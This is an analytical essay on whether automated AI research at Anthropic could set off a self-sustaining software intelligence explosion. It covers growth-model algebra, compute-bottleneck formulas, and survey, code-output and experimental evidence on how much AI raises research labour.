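The growth rate is proportional, such as 50% a year, and E is research effort. The exponent λ (lambda) sets how much extra effort raises the growth rate. If λ is 0.6, doubling effort multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.6, or about 1.5. The increase is less than double because people working at the same time duplicate some work. The exponent β (beta) sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.25, each doubling of software divides the growth rate by 2^0.25, or about 1.2.

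The equation so far could describe almost any technology. AI differs because better software also supplies more research labour (stage 1). More copies of a model can run on the same chips, or each copy can be faster or more capable. Suppose labour grows in proportion to A^a, so that each doubling of software multiplies labour by 2^a.

Suppose that in stage 2, effort is proportional to labour^b while compute stays fixed. In the chemistry laboratory, b is below 1 because new chemists have to wait for benches.

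Putting the two stages together, effort grows in proportion to (A^a)^b, which is A^(ab). The growth equation raises effort to the power λ, so that part becomes A^(abλ). Multiplying by A^(−β) gives

growth rate of A ∝ A^(abλ − β)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". If the exponent is positive, software grows faster as it gets better. That happens when abλ is greater than β, or, dividing both sides by β, when

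a × b × (λ/β) > 1

The left-hand side is the loop strength. At exactly 1, software grows at a constant percentage rate. Below 1, it keeps improving, but at a falling rate.

The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, r, and it corresponds to stage 3. Doubling effort multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, and each later doubling of software divides it by 2^β. So r is the number of times software can double before the growth rate falls back to what it was before effort doubled.

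One doubling of software leads to *a* doublings of labour, which lead to *a* × *b* doublings of effort, which lead to *a* × *b* × *r* further doublings of software. Progress accelerates if *a* × *b* × *r* is greater than 1, because each doubling of software then leads to more than one further doubling.

Davidson's loop starts from the ECI instead of A, but this makes little difference here because, with compute fixed, each doubling of A should add about the same number of points to the ECI.

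### Two worked cases

Greenblatt's formula, labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45, has what economists call a Cobb-Douglas form. When compute is fixed, only the labour term can change, so b is 0.55 no matter how many times labour has already doubled.

This example uses b = 0.55 and, for illustration, r = 1.5. If a = 1, each doubling of software doubles labour, the loop strength is 1 × 0.55 × 1.5, or about 0.83, and progress slows. If a = 1.5, each doubling of software multiplies labour by about 2.8, the loop strength is about 1.24, and progress accelerates.

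The two cases diverge at a rate that depends on β. Suppose β is 0.5 and software first takes three months to double. With a = 1, each doubling takes about 6% longer than the last, and after ten doublings the next one takes five and a half months. With a = 1.5, each doubling takes about 8% less time than the last, and after ten doublings the next one takes about six weeks. If nothing else changed, software would then become infinitely good in a little over three years, which is impossible, so a realistic model needs a ceiling.

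The two cases divide at a value of about 1.2 for a. No one can measure a or b precisely enough to be sure which side of such a line AI research falls on. Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, also considers labour exponents of 0.7 and 0.3 "somewhat plausible". With r still at 1.5, an exponent of 0.7 would raise the slowing case to 1.05, just enough for progress to accelerate. An exponent of 0.3 would lower the accelerating case to about 0.68, so progress would slow.

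Greenblatt also limits the formula to changes of less than about thirtyfold in labour or compute, and full automation could increase labour much more than that. The formula measures labour by how fast employees work, and doubling their speed helps much more than doubling their number. So a company that uses better software to run twice as many copies of its model has not doubled labour in Greenblatt's sense. Any estimate of *a* used with these exponents has to allow for this.

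The three numbers multiply, so one very weak stage can prevent acceleration. Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker used the same growth equation in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), but treated experiment compute as the only input to research effort. They considered this assumption plausible, and it simplified their forecasts. The assumption amounts to setting b to zero, which makes the loop strength zero however much labour AI supplies.

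### What Davidson believed in 2025

Davidson had been estimating loop strength well before METR went to Anthropic. In March 2025, Davidson and Daniel Eth argued in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that feedback from automated research could overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas. They focused on whether returns to research were high enough. That August, Davidson and Houlden (2025) tried to estimate how dramatic the result would be in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*

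Their paper also uses the letter r, but for the whole loop strength. They define a doubling of software as any improvement that helps research as much as doubling the number of AI researchers would, so a equals 1. Their r combines λ/β with the effect of fixed compute. Their central values are 0.5 for b and 0.6 for λ. With β at 0.25, returns to research are 2.4 and the loop strength is 1.2.

They arrived at 1.2 by adjusting a historical estimate from Epoch AI, which found that the efficiency of training image-recognition software had doubled 1.4 times each time the number of researchers doubled. They made the following adjustments.

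| Reason for adjustment | Loop strength afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate, from image recognition | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also produces more capable AI researchers | 2.8 |
| Models also gain from improvements after their main training | 4 |
| Compute for experiments would stop growing | 3 |
| Researchers would get no larger machines on which to discover new methods | 1.7 |
| Returns would worsen as software approached its limits | 1.2 |

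The reduction from 3 to 1.7 comes from comparing two measurements. Epoch AI found that efficiency doubled every nine months, while an OpenAI study that held the level of performance fixed found that it doubled every sixteen. Davidson and Houlden multiplied 3 by 9/16 because they reasoned that some of the faster progress had depended on ever larger machines.

An estimate like this could easily be above 1 when the true value is below it, or the reverse. For example, the step from 2.8 to 4 depends on a judgment about how much improvements after the main training are worth. Without that step, and with the others kept in proportion, the final figure would be about 0.8. Davidson and Houlden gave a wide range, from 0.4 to 3.6, and thought the value was as likely to be between 0.4 and 1.2 as between 1.2 and 3.6. This implies a probability of about 60% that progress would accelerate, at least at first.

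Even at 1.2, the acceleration would start gently, with each doubling of software taking about 3% less time than the last. Their model lowers the loop strength as software approaches a ceiling, which they place 6 to 16 factors of ten above the software that first automates research. On their central estimate, progress speeds up until training is a few factors of ten more efficient, then starts to slow.

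They turned these estimates into forecasts by running many simulations with compute held constant. In each simulation, 30 AI systems replace each human researcher. Each system is as capable as the researcher but thinks 30 times as fast, so labour increases 900-fold. Software progress immediately speeds up to between 2 and 32 times its 2020 to 2024 pace, with a central estimate of 8. The loop strength then determines whether progress gets faster still.

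They put the probability of fitting more than three years of AI progress into less than one year at about 60%, and of fitting in more than ten years at about 20%. For a period of four months, the probabilities are about 40% and 10%. A year of AI progress means a year of total progress at recent rates, including the part that came from more compute. If software supplied half of that total, as they assume, three years of progress in one year requires six years of software progress.

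The 60% chance of three years of progress in one includes some simulated worlds that fail Davidson's test for an intelligence explosion. At the central estimate, automation immediately makes software progress eight times as fast. If it stayed at that speed for a year without accelerating further, the company would make eight years of software progress, equivalent to four years of total progress. The chance that progress would accelerate after automation, also about 60%, is a better guide to Davidson's earlier view of an explosion, though it includes cases in which the acceleration soon ends.

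Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't put much faith in its specific numbers. But it gives a useful starting point for the later update. In 2025, before METR's report, Davidson already thought acceleration was somewhat more likely than not.

### A lower estimate from economists

In July 2026, a few months before the Anthropic assessment appeared, METR (2026) published a note on the same question by two of its researchers, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, about a paper they had written with seven other economists. They avoid using "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because some people use it for any feedback from AI to its own improvement, and others only for fully autonomous or accelerating growth. They ask instead whether there would be "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI speeds up its own progress without growth in human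 labour, compute or other outside inputs.

This is essentially the condition that loop strength exceeds 1. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, divide the loop a little differently from Davidson. They multiply the returns to research by how much research effort increases with capability and by how much capability increases with better software. Their measure of effort already accounts for scarce compute, so its response to capability covers both stage 1 and stage 2. The METR note calls the effect of capability on the rate of software progress the most uncertain relationship in the model.

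The estimated returns to research are about 1. Recent studies suggest that software efficiency, research staff and computing power had all been roughly tripling each year, so each doubling of research effort came with about one doubling of software efficiency. Data on older models suggest that each doubling of software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the ECI. For the loop to sustain itself, a 4.5-point gain has to double research effort, or increase it by about 15% per point.

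The paper compares this threshold with Anthropic's recent experience. When the company released its coding agent alongside Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff later reported in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. The company's models had improved by about 16 points by then, so each point raised productivity by about 9% (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). On these figures, the loop strength would be a little under 0.6.

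Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high. It also measures labour, and effort should grow less than labour if a lack of compute delays experiments. With Greenblatt's exponent, four times the labour gives about 2.15 times the effort, or only 5% per point. That would put the loop strength nearer 0.3.

The estimate could also be too low, because the 9% is an average over all 16 points, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be rising. If nearly all of the fourfold increase had come with the last eight points, each of those would have brought a gain of about 19%, which is above the threshold.

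The returns to research could also be higher. The estimate of 1 assumes that software efficiency triples each year, but the paper also lists an estimate of tenfold growth that includes all kinds of improvement. If effort still triples, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% per point. The same survey answer would then put the loop strength above 1. Because changing this one input reverses the conclusion, the calculation is weak evidence of whether Anthropic's loop strength is above or below 1.

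The METR note calls its calibration "very loose" and describes itself as a first draft. It lists several reasons an acceleration might stop early, including shortages of data and of compute for training, running models or experiments. But it does not find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and it says a long and rapid acceleration cannot be ruled out. Davidson's reading of METR's Anthropic assessment is interesting partly because the note came out before that assessment, and the new evidence bears most directly on the quantity that was least certain in the note.

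### How a weak loop can double the pace

The condition that the loop strength be above 1 assumes fixed compute, and Anthropic's compute is still growing. So even if Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast as before, and AI is the main cause, this doesn't show that the loop strength is already above 1.

A loop of strength 0.5 shows why this matters. Suppose growing compute brings one doubling of software. The better software increases research labour and brings another half a doubling, which then brings a quarter, then an eighth, and so on. The total approaches two doublings. Once growth has settled, software improves twice as fast as it would without the loop, and stays at that pace for as long as the outside inputs keep growing at the same rate. In general, a loop of strength s below 1 multiplies the growth rate by

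1 / (1 − s)

Now suppose AI was almost no help with research a few years ago and has since become useful enough to raise the loop strength from zero to 0.5. The pace of software progress would gradually double, and an observer could easily mistake this for the beginning of an explosion. Doubling the pace of overall progress takes a somewhat stronger loop, because part of that progress comes directly from larger training runs. If software accounts for two thirds of progress, as Greenblatt guesses, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast, which requires a loop strength of 0.6.

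METR found that training compute did not grow faster than before, but this possibility remains because a weak feedback loop can amplify steady growth. Compute for experiments may have grown faster than before. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to give its researchers proportionately more computing power once AI made them more productive.

Forethought's *Speed-up calculator* applies similar reasoning to the period after full automation. It estimates how much faster software would improve if there were no intelligence explosion and compute kept growing at a constant rate. Part of the gain comes from the AI workforce growing faster than a human workforce could. Full automation could therefore bring a large and lasting speed-up even if the feedback loop is too weak for progress to accelerate on its own.

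Outside Davidson's test, compute need not grow at a constant rate. Better AI could earn more money to spend on chips, or help design and make them. Forethought estimates about an 80% chance that the chip-production loop alone could sustain accelerating progress. So AI progress could still accelerate if the software loop were below 1, but this would depend on building factories and power stations, which takes much longer than building a new version of a model.

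### Gains that run out

AI can also give research a temporary boost by taking over more and more of its tasks. Suppose half the work in a typical project is coding, and AI learns to do all of it almost instantly. The researchers can then spend all their time on the other half and finish twice as many projects. If AI next takes over half of the remaining work, their output doubles again.

This cannot continue after full automation, because no human tasks are left to take over. From then on, labour can grow only if AI does the same tasks better or faster, or if the company can run more copies. Someone who measured stage 1 during the handover might find that a was 1.5, when the lasting value was 1. In the worked cases, that change in a alone lowers the loop strength from 1.24 to 0.83.

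The error could also go the other way. While people still do part of the work, they slow down the rest, and a better model improves only the share that AI does. After full automation, every model improvement applies to all the research labour. The loop might therefore be weak now and strengthen just as the last human tasks are automated.

Even within automated work, AI may run out of easy improvements. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot speeds up the harvest at first, but it can pick only the low-hanging fruit, which runs out sooner the faster the robot works.

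Cunningham and colleagues show how this could produce a "growth spurt" that ends. Suppose training a model involves two steps that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that step ten times as efficient reduces the total compute needed by 45%, and further improvements to it can never bring the reduction above 50%. Some methods also have low limits of their own. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, research can at most double that.

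Loop strength could be above 1 for a few months during such a spurt, which would temporarily pass the algebraic test. But Davidson is asking whether acceleration continues all the way to superintelligence, which requires the loop to stay strong as AI uses up one kind of improvement after another.

A steady pace would not be good evidence against an explosion. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a similar growth model and finds that the loop can become self-amplifying before any acceleration is visible, and that rapid progress can occur without self-amplification. For example, with β at 0.5, a loop strength of 1.05 would shorten each doubling of software by less than 2%, which is too little to detect in a year of noisy benchmark scores.

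The cleanest experiment would be to hold a company's compute fixed for a year or two and see whether its progress sped up or slowed down. No leading AI company has an incentive to try this while its competitors are buying chips. Davidson therefore has to estimate the stages one at a time, from evidence gathered while compute was growing and people were still doing much of the work.

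## Stage 1: how much research labour a gain in capability brings

In one year, Anthropic's models made as much progress on AECI as they would previously have made in about two years. Research labour rose over the same year by far more than Davidson would have expected from a gain of that size. He concludes that each point on the index brings more labour than he had assumed, and he now considers this stage "much stronger than I thought". In his first version, he described a moderate increase in the index that led to a big increase in labour.

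METR published a measurement of the gain in capability, but the rise in research labour is harder to measure because nobody can count quality-adjusted labour directly. Davidson gives no figure for how much labour rose or how much he had expected it to rise. Cotra started from the doubled pace of progress and estimated how much extra labour it would take to produce that.

### From a doubled pace to tenfold labour

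Growth in training compute did not speed up, so better methods must account for the whole speed-up. If methods used to account for two thirds of progress, as Greenblatt guesses, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. If they used to account for half, they have to improve three times as fast. Cotra also arrives at 2.5 to 3, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

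Improving methods takes experiment compute as well as labour. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, which gives each an exponent of 0.5 in the Cobb-Douglas form. Labour then has to rise by the square of the speed-up in methods, so doubling the speed takes four times the labour.

That much labour would start the faster pace but not sustain it. In the past, more hiring and compute roughly made up for ideas getting harder to find. Researchers who improve their methods 2.5 times as fast also use up the easy ideas 2.5 times as fast, while the company keeps hiring at about the old rate. The uplift from AI must therefore keep growing just to maintain the new pace.

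The growth equation shows roughly how much this adds. Suppose software used to triple each year and has now improved 2.5 times as fast for six months. It is about 2.3 times as good as it would have been on the old trend. If β (the exponent for how quickly ideas get harder to find) is 0.25, researchers need about 1.23 times as much effort to keep up that pace, and so about 1.5 times as much labour. The required uplift in labour therefore rises from 2.5 squared, or 6.25, to about 9.4. After a full year it would be about 14. If β is 0.5, it would reach about 14 after only six months.

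Cotra puts the figure at about ten, but calls it very uncertain and says it could plausibly be substantially higher or lower. If it is right, it is as though every Anthropic researcher were thinking, reading, typing and doing everything else ten times as fast.

This is much more than having ten times as many researchers. Ten people cannot do a year of one person's work in five weeks if each step depends on the last. They also have to spend time keeping one another informed. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have matched the speed-up by hiring any number of people. Linch quotes a stronger version of the remark, that even hiring "every qualified human in the world" would probably not be enough.

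### How the answer depends on the weight given to labour

Giving labour and compute equal weights is convenient, but the answer changes a lot with other weights. The table shows the uplift needed at equal weights and at Greenblatt's two alternatives, 0.7 and 0.3 for labour, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Its columns assume that AI has sped up overall progress by a factor of 2, 1.7 or 1.3. The first attributes the full doubling to AI, the second follows from METR's guess about AI's share, and the third follows from METR's lower estimate, which includes other companies' models. All three assume that methods previously accounted for two thirds of progress.

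| Weight on labour | AI doubles progress | AI multiplies progress by 1.7 | AI multiplies progress by 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3.7 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 6.3 | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| 0.3 | 21 | 11 | 3.5 |

A labour uplift of 21 would be astonishing, but 1.7 is close to what Greenblatt thought Anthropic already had in April. Redwood Research published his estimate that month, which was about 1.55 for all work and 1.75 for research engineering. Someone who accepts the lower speed-up and gives labour a high weight therefore has little reason to revise their view of stage 1.

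The weights matter less to the feedback loop than they appear to in the table. In the first column, research effort is 2.5 times as high in every row. A low weight means that extra labour does little for research when compute is scarce, so a great deal of labour must have been added to produce the observed speed-up. The more severe a compute bottleneck someone expects, the stronger they should therefore think stage 1 is and the weaker they should think stage 2 is, while the product of the two stays the same. It would be a mistake to combine the uplift of 21, which comes from a pessimistic view of compute, with an optimistic view of how much labour can achieve.

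Tenfold labour also looks less dramatic when spread over the gain in capability that produced it. The best models have recently gained 14 points a year on Epoch AI's public index, so two years of progress at that pace is 28 points. If AI gave no uplift at the start and a tenfold uplift at the end, each point added about 9% to labour, the same as the average implied by Anthropic's fourfold survey result in the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues. If the uplift was already 1.5 at the start, each point added about 7%. With equal weights, tenfold labour adds only about 4% per point to research effort, which is less than that calculation requires for self-sustaining acceleration, whether returns to research are 1 or 2.1.

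Davidson's revision can still be right even if the loop has not passed a threshold, because it depends on what he expected beforehand. AI was of little use in research for most of the time its scores were climbing, so a forecaster could reasonably have expected another two years' worth of points to bring much less labour than this. The latest points may also have brought more labour than the first, which an average would not show.

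### What Anthropic's staff report

Cotra notes that tenfold fits surprisingly well with informal reports from Anthropic's employees, who put their uplift from the company's internal models at about 12. Earlier figures were lower. In one Anthropic system card, heavy users of the company's AI tools reported a median uplift of 2 and a mean above 3, according to a thread quoted by LessWrong user wunan. The thread's author suspected that people had inflated the numbers. In another survey of 130 employees in March 2026, the median estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was 4, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. Anthropic thought the true value was a bit lower.

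Taken literally, these answers mean that labour has tripled since March. But people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. In a 2025 METR trial, which Kwa describes, experienced open-source developers did some of their tasks with AI and some without. They thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. Some of that error came from inexperience with the tools, which is hardly a problem at Anthropic. Still, when METR reviewed the company's February risk report, it cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions, and criticised how the survey framed them.

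The word "productivity" is also ambiguous. An employee may be thinking of how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI, but much of that work may have been done only because AI made it quick. A researcher who makes twenty charts in the time one used to take is twenty times as fast at making charts, but may learn no more from them than from three well-chosen ones. Greenblatt complained in April that Anthropic had not made clear which kind of uplift its survey measured. He suspected that well-informed employees who had thought carefully about the question would give an answer closer to 1.5 than to 4.

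METR (2026) tried to separate speed from value in a survey published in May. Respondents said AI made their work about three times as fast, but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. If Anthropic's staff were thinking of speed when they answered 12, and the same proportions held for them, AI would make their work 5.6 to 8 times as valuable. METR saw reasons to suspect that even its respondents' estimates of value were too high.

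A constant exaggeration would do limited damage to Davidson's argument, because stage 1 depends on how much uplift has grown. If employees always reported double their true uplift, the true figure would still have tripled since March. However, the exaggeration has probably grown. As AI does more work, more of it is work that nobody would have done before, and it gets harder to remember how long things used to take.

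The match between 10 and 12 is also weaker support than it looks. Reasonable weights in Cotra's method gave anything from 3.7 to 21 for a doubling, so it could also have matched very different answers from the staff.

### An estimate from code

Kwa's July estimate is based on the eightfold rise in the code that Anthropic's contributors add each day, not on anyone's opinion. *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's account of its own automation, shows that lines of code per engineer stay constant from 2021 to 2024. The number starts to rise in 2025, when Claude began to run code instead of only suggesting it, and rises faster from 2026, when models began to work alone for longer.

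In the simplest version of Kwa's model, research output is

code^0.5 × other work^0.5

where the exponents reflect a guess that researchers used to spend half their time coding. "Other work" covers everything else, such as reading, planning and discussing results. If AI does nothing for that half, eight times as much code multiplies research output by 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

The estimated gain in researchers' overall output depends little on whether extra code can make up for a lack of other work. If code is of little use without other work, researchers will spend less of their time coding as it gets faster. Producing eight times as much code in that reduced time would require AI to have made each hour of coding about 23 times as productive, and the freed time raises overall output by a factor of about 2.7. If code is a good substitute for other work, researchers will spend more time coding,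 so a smaller gain per hour explains the eightfold rise, and overall output rises by a factor of about 2.9.

The quality of the code matters much more. In METR's 2025 trial, developers' code was probably between 1.2 and 2.6 times as long when they used AI. Kwa's central guess of 1.83 would reduce the eightfold rise to 4.4-fold and the uplift to about 2.1. Nate Rush, a colleague at METR, suggested that AI might make code 1.5 times as long and that about half of what remained might be of very low value. That would reduce the rise to about 2.7-fold and, by the same formula, the uplift to 1.6. The Decoder reported that Anthropic itself has called the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. After weighing such problems, Kwa chose a central estimate of about 2.5 for coding agents alone.

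That is far below ten. With eight times as much code, a tenfold uplift would require researchers to do about 12 times as much of everything else too, which is hard to believe because they still have to read results and attend meetings. But Kwa's figures are from the spring, and Anthropic's code output has since risen sharply. In October, Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* cited a securities filing saying that engineers were contributing over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Kwa's simple formula gives an uplift of 6.7 for that increase. To bring the uplift to ten, other work would only need to have slightly more than doubled.

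The same formula can estimate how much labour grew over roughly the year METR studied. Code output was about 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, which implies an uplift of 1.6. An uplift of 6.7 by the third quarter of 2026 would mean that labour had risen about fourfold, which supports Davidson's view that it grew quickly. But code output rose more than fivefold between the second and third quarters, and researchers probably didn't become that much better at using code in three months. If only a fifth of the third quarter's code was as useful as earlier code, the uplift was 3, hardly more than in the spring.

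### A measured comparison between two models

A randomised experiment can avoid some of these problems. For METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active human time to do the same task, which was to make a fine-tuning script (a program that gives an existing model further training) run faster.

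Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match the performance that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so the newer model made participants about 1.8 times as fast. Anthropic released the two models about four months apart, and three such steps in a year would multiply labour by almost six.

Because the task was fixed, participants could not inflate the result by doing extra work of little value, and METR did not have to rely on their impressions. The experiment is good evidence that a moderate gain in capability can bring a large gain in labour on some research tasks. But it is a pilot with one task, and that task suits AI unusually well because anyone can time a script and see at once whether a change helped. The experiment also limited only human hours, so a model that can work longer without supervision will do well on this measure, partly by using more computing time for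 each hour of its user's attention.

### Work that looks finished

Research labour depends on quality as well as quantity, so Davidson's premise fails if AI produces large amounts of mediocre research. Epoch AI tested the quality of AI work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), published in November. Its staff gave six recent models tasks from their own jobs and graded the output by hand. On every task, all six models fell short of the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, although two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would.

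On the research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This preference is a particular problem for automated research, because an AI that can't tell when its work falls short won't know when to try again. People then have to check the work, and their time limits how much of the AI's output a company can use.

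The scores also show that Epoch AI's index predicts useful labour only loosely. Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra score about the same on the index, but GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on these tasks, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, so "labour per point" is at best an average over many models. Anthropic's uplift may partly reflect how well Claude suits research, or how well Anthropic's staff have learned to use it, and another company might get less labour from a model with the same index score.

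Still, an assistant can save a researcher many hours without matching employees' work. Linch argues that METR's findings are evidence about what AI research requires. Models that could not run a medium-sized internet business can evidently still speed up AI research a great deal, so such research may be closer to a well-defined field like mathematics than to entrepreneurship. That inference depends on METR being right that AI caused most of the speed-up, and Tadepalli's rival explanation, faster growth in experiment compute, would weaken it. But if most research tasks at an AI company come with a score to improve, the weaknesses that Epoch AI found would hinder Anthropic less than they hinder Epoch AI.

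### Better AI workers or more of them

A company can also get more research labour by running its existing models more. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who says AI companies use their own AIs with "like 10,000x more compute" than outsiders do. That figure is loose, but Patel reported that the heaviest AI users at OpenAI increased their daily use of coding agents about sevenfold over the summer.

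Some of the recent growth in labour therefore probably came from using more chips. This is a problem for Davidson's inference, because his test holds compute fixed. A company with a fixed stock of chips can move some from serving customers to research, but only once. If labour rose fourfold partly because the company ran twice as many agents, better models accounted for only a factor of two.

The two causes are hard to separate, because a better model gives a company good reason to run more copies. An agent that fails at most tasks is not worth running, but once it starts to succeed, the company may find it worthwhile to run thousands of copies. The gain in capability would then have caused the increase in research labour, but the next gain would not bring a similar increase without more chips.

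### After coding

Much of the recent gain came from Claude taking over most of the coding, which can happen only once. Before February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code Anthropic merged. Its share was more than 80% by May 2026 and over 90% by September. According to Kwa, the system card for Claude Mythos Preview described April's speed-up as concentrated in engineering rather than research judgment. If a gain of a few points on the index was enough for Claude to take over most of a researcher's coding, those points were unusually valuable, and later ones may bring less research labour.

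Respondents to METR's May survey expected a slowdown of this kind. They thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. For March 2027 they predicted 2.5 times, a much smaller proportional gain than they reported for the year before. Their forecast deserves limited weight, since people who struggle to judge how AI affects their work now are unlikely to predict its future effect well.

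Some evidence suggests that the gains have continued after the first wave of automation. According to Kwa, AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code in late 2025, before the company released either of the models in METR's experiment. The 1.8-fold difference between the models therefore reflects better work by AI on a task it could already help with, and such improvement could continue after full automation. The share of research projects that Claude leads has also risen quickly since February, which would be surprising if AI were only automating the rest of coding.

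Neither result shows that the next 28 points will bring another tenfold increase. Once AI does almost all of the coding, further progress in coding saves people little time, and the remaining human work is mostly what Epoch AI found models bad at. If AI learns to choose experiments and recognise important results about as quickly as it learned to code, labour could grow faster than it has so far, because people would no longer hold up the rest of the work. If those skills improve slowly, Davidson's strong stage 1 would describe only an unusually productive year, and the uplift would stop growing well before the compounding that Cotra considers could lead to superintelligence.

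## Stage 2: whether more labour helps when compute is limited

If Cotra's estimate is right, Anthropic's researchers now do about ten times as much work as they would without AI. In the chemistry laboratory, every chemist would be working ten times as fast with the same ten benches. Stage 2 is about how much more chemistry they would get done.

On the most extreme view, the fast chemists would get almost nothing more done, because the benches are already full and extra labour barely helps unless the supply of benches also starts to grow faster. A moderate view is that they can do much more with the same benches, by planning better and dropping weak ideas sooner, but that this eventually stops working. Davidson describes this as compute capping the speed-up at several times today's pace. Others think there is no important cap, because a company with enough research labour could keep finding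 ways to learn more from each experiment until it reached superintelligence.

### A formula with a ceiling

Economists often describe this kind of disagreement with a formula that has a "constant elasticity of substitution", or CES. With equal weights on the two inputs, it is

research effort = (½ × labour^ρ + ½ × compute^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

"Compute" here means experiment compute. Both inputs start at 1, so effort starts at 1 too.

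The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace the other. Suppose researchers become 10% more expensive relative to compute. A company that minimises its costs will use about 5% more compute per researcher if σ is 0.5, and about 10% more if σ is 1. A σ of 0 is like a lab where each chemist needs exactly one bench, so with ten benches, an eleventh chemist adds nothing. When σ is 1, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas form that Greenblatt uses, in which more labour always helps. When σ is above 1, more labour can eventually substitute for additional compute.

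If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so the labour term shrinks towards zero as labour grows. With compute fixed at 1, effort therefore cannot exceed 2^(σ/(1 − σ)). The table shows this ceiling for three values of σ, along with the effort that results from a tenfold increase in labour and from the 900-fold increase that Davidson and Houlden assumed at full automation.

| σ | Effort with tenfold labour | Effort with 900-fold labour | Ceiling |
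|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 2/3 | 2.3 | 3.7 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.2 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 30 | none |

With tenfold labour, the rows are still fairly close together. With 900-fold labour, the highest is 15 times the lowest.

The ceilings also depend on weighting labour and compute equally. Cunningham and colleagues show that a company that minimises its costs will spend on each input in proportion to how strongly effort responds to it. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If labour has a weight of one third, the ceilings fall to 1.5, 2.25 and about 5. If compute has a weight of one third instead, they rise to 3, 9 and 81.

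### What a doubling of progress can test

If better methods used to account for two thirds of AI progress, doubling the overall pace takes 2.5 times as much research effort. With σ at 0.5, extra labour can't raise research effort beyond a ceiling of 2 times, so no amount of it is enough. With σ at 2/3 it takes about 14 times the labour, with 0.8 about 8 times, and with 1 about 6 times. So if AI labour alone did double Anthropic's progress, 0.5 is too low, but any of the other three values could be right. Choosing among them requires knowing whether the labour uplift was about 6, 8 or 14, and the available estimates run from about 2.5 to 12, depending on the method and the month.

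Weaker readings of the evidence are compatible even with the ceiling of 2. METR's guess about AI's share implies that AI multiplied progress by about 1.7, which requires an effort of 2.05. That is only just above the ceiling, and METR's uncertainty is much larger than the difference. METR's lower estimate of the acceleration implies that AI multiplied progress by about 1.3. This requires an effort of 1.45, which 2.6 times the labour could supply if σ is 0.5.

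The evidence counts more clearly against values of σ near zero. If σ were 0.2, the ceiling would be about 1.2, and AI labour could have sped up overall progress by at most 13%.

Davidson first made a stronger claim, writing on 12 November that extra labour had already made Anthropic about twice as fast, and that this "rules out" strong bottleneck views he had seen economists endorse. A footnote defined such a view: if growth in only one input accelerates, the other input holds back progress, so the extra labour makes little difference. Six days later, he wrote only that the evidence "counts against the most extreme bottleneck view". He also now attributed AI's leading role to a guess by METR, and specified that growth in *training* compute had not sped up.

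The softer wording is better because a doubling could be consistent with even the extreme view if Anthropic had started adding experiment compute faster. Also, an economist who thinks σ is 0.5 believes in a strong bottleneck, but would still expect ten times as much labour to speed up overall progress by about 50%.

Davidson calls this "only a minor update", and a hypothetical example shows why. A forecaster gives the extreme view a 10% chance and the other two 45% each. If METR's evidence ruled out the extreme view and fitted the other two equally well, each of those would rise to 50%, making the forecaster only five percentage points more confident that there is no important cap. Someone who had given the extreme view a 50% chance would change their mind much more, but Davidson already found the moderate views more plausible. He still thinks compute bottlenecks are "very plausible" and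 an intelligence explosion is "far from inevitable".

The evidence might rule out a slightly wider range of σ than this. The figures above assume that doubling research effort doubles the pace at which methods improve. With λ at 0.6, Davidson and Houlden's central value, doubling effort multiplies the pace by only 1.5, because some work is duplicated. The ceilings of 2, 4 and 16 on effort then become ceilings of 1.5, 2.3 and 5.3 on the pace of software progress. A full doubling of overall progress, which needs software to improve 2.5 times as fast, would then rule out a σ of 2/3 as well, though a factor of 1.7 would not.

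### Acceleration can end far below the ceiling

A cap at several times today's pace may sound generous, but Davidson's test is whether progress keeps accelerating, and acceleration can stop long before research gets near the cap. The reason is that b, the exponent that links labour to effort in the loop, is no longer constant. In the CES formula with equal weights and compute fixed at 1,

b = labour^ρ / (1 + labour^ρ)

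This starts at 0.5 and, if σ is below 1, falls as labour grows.

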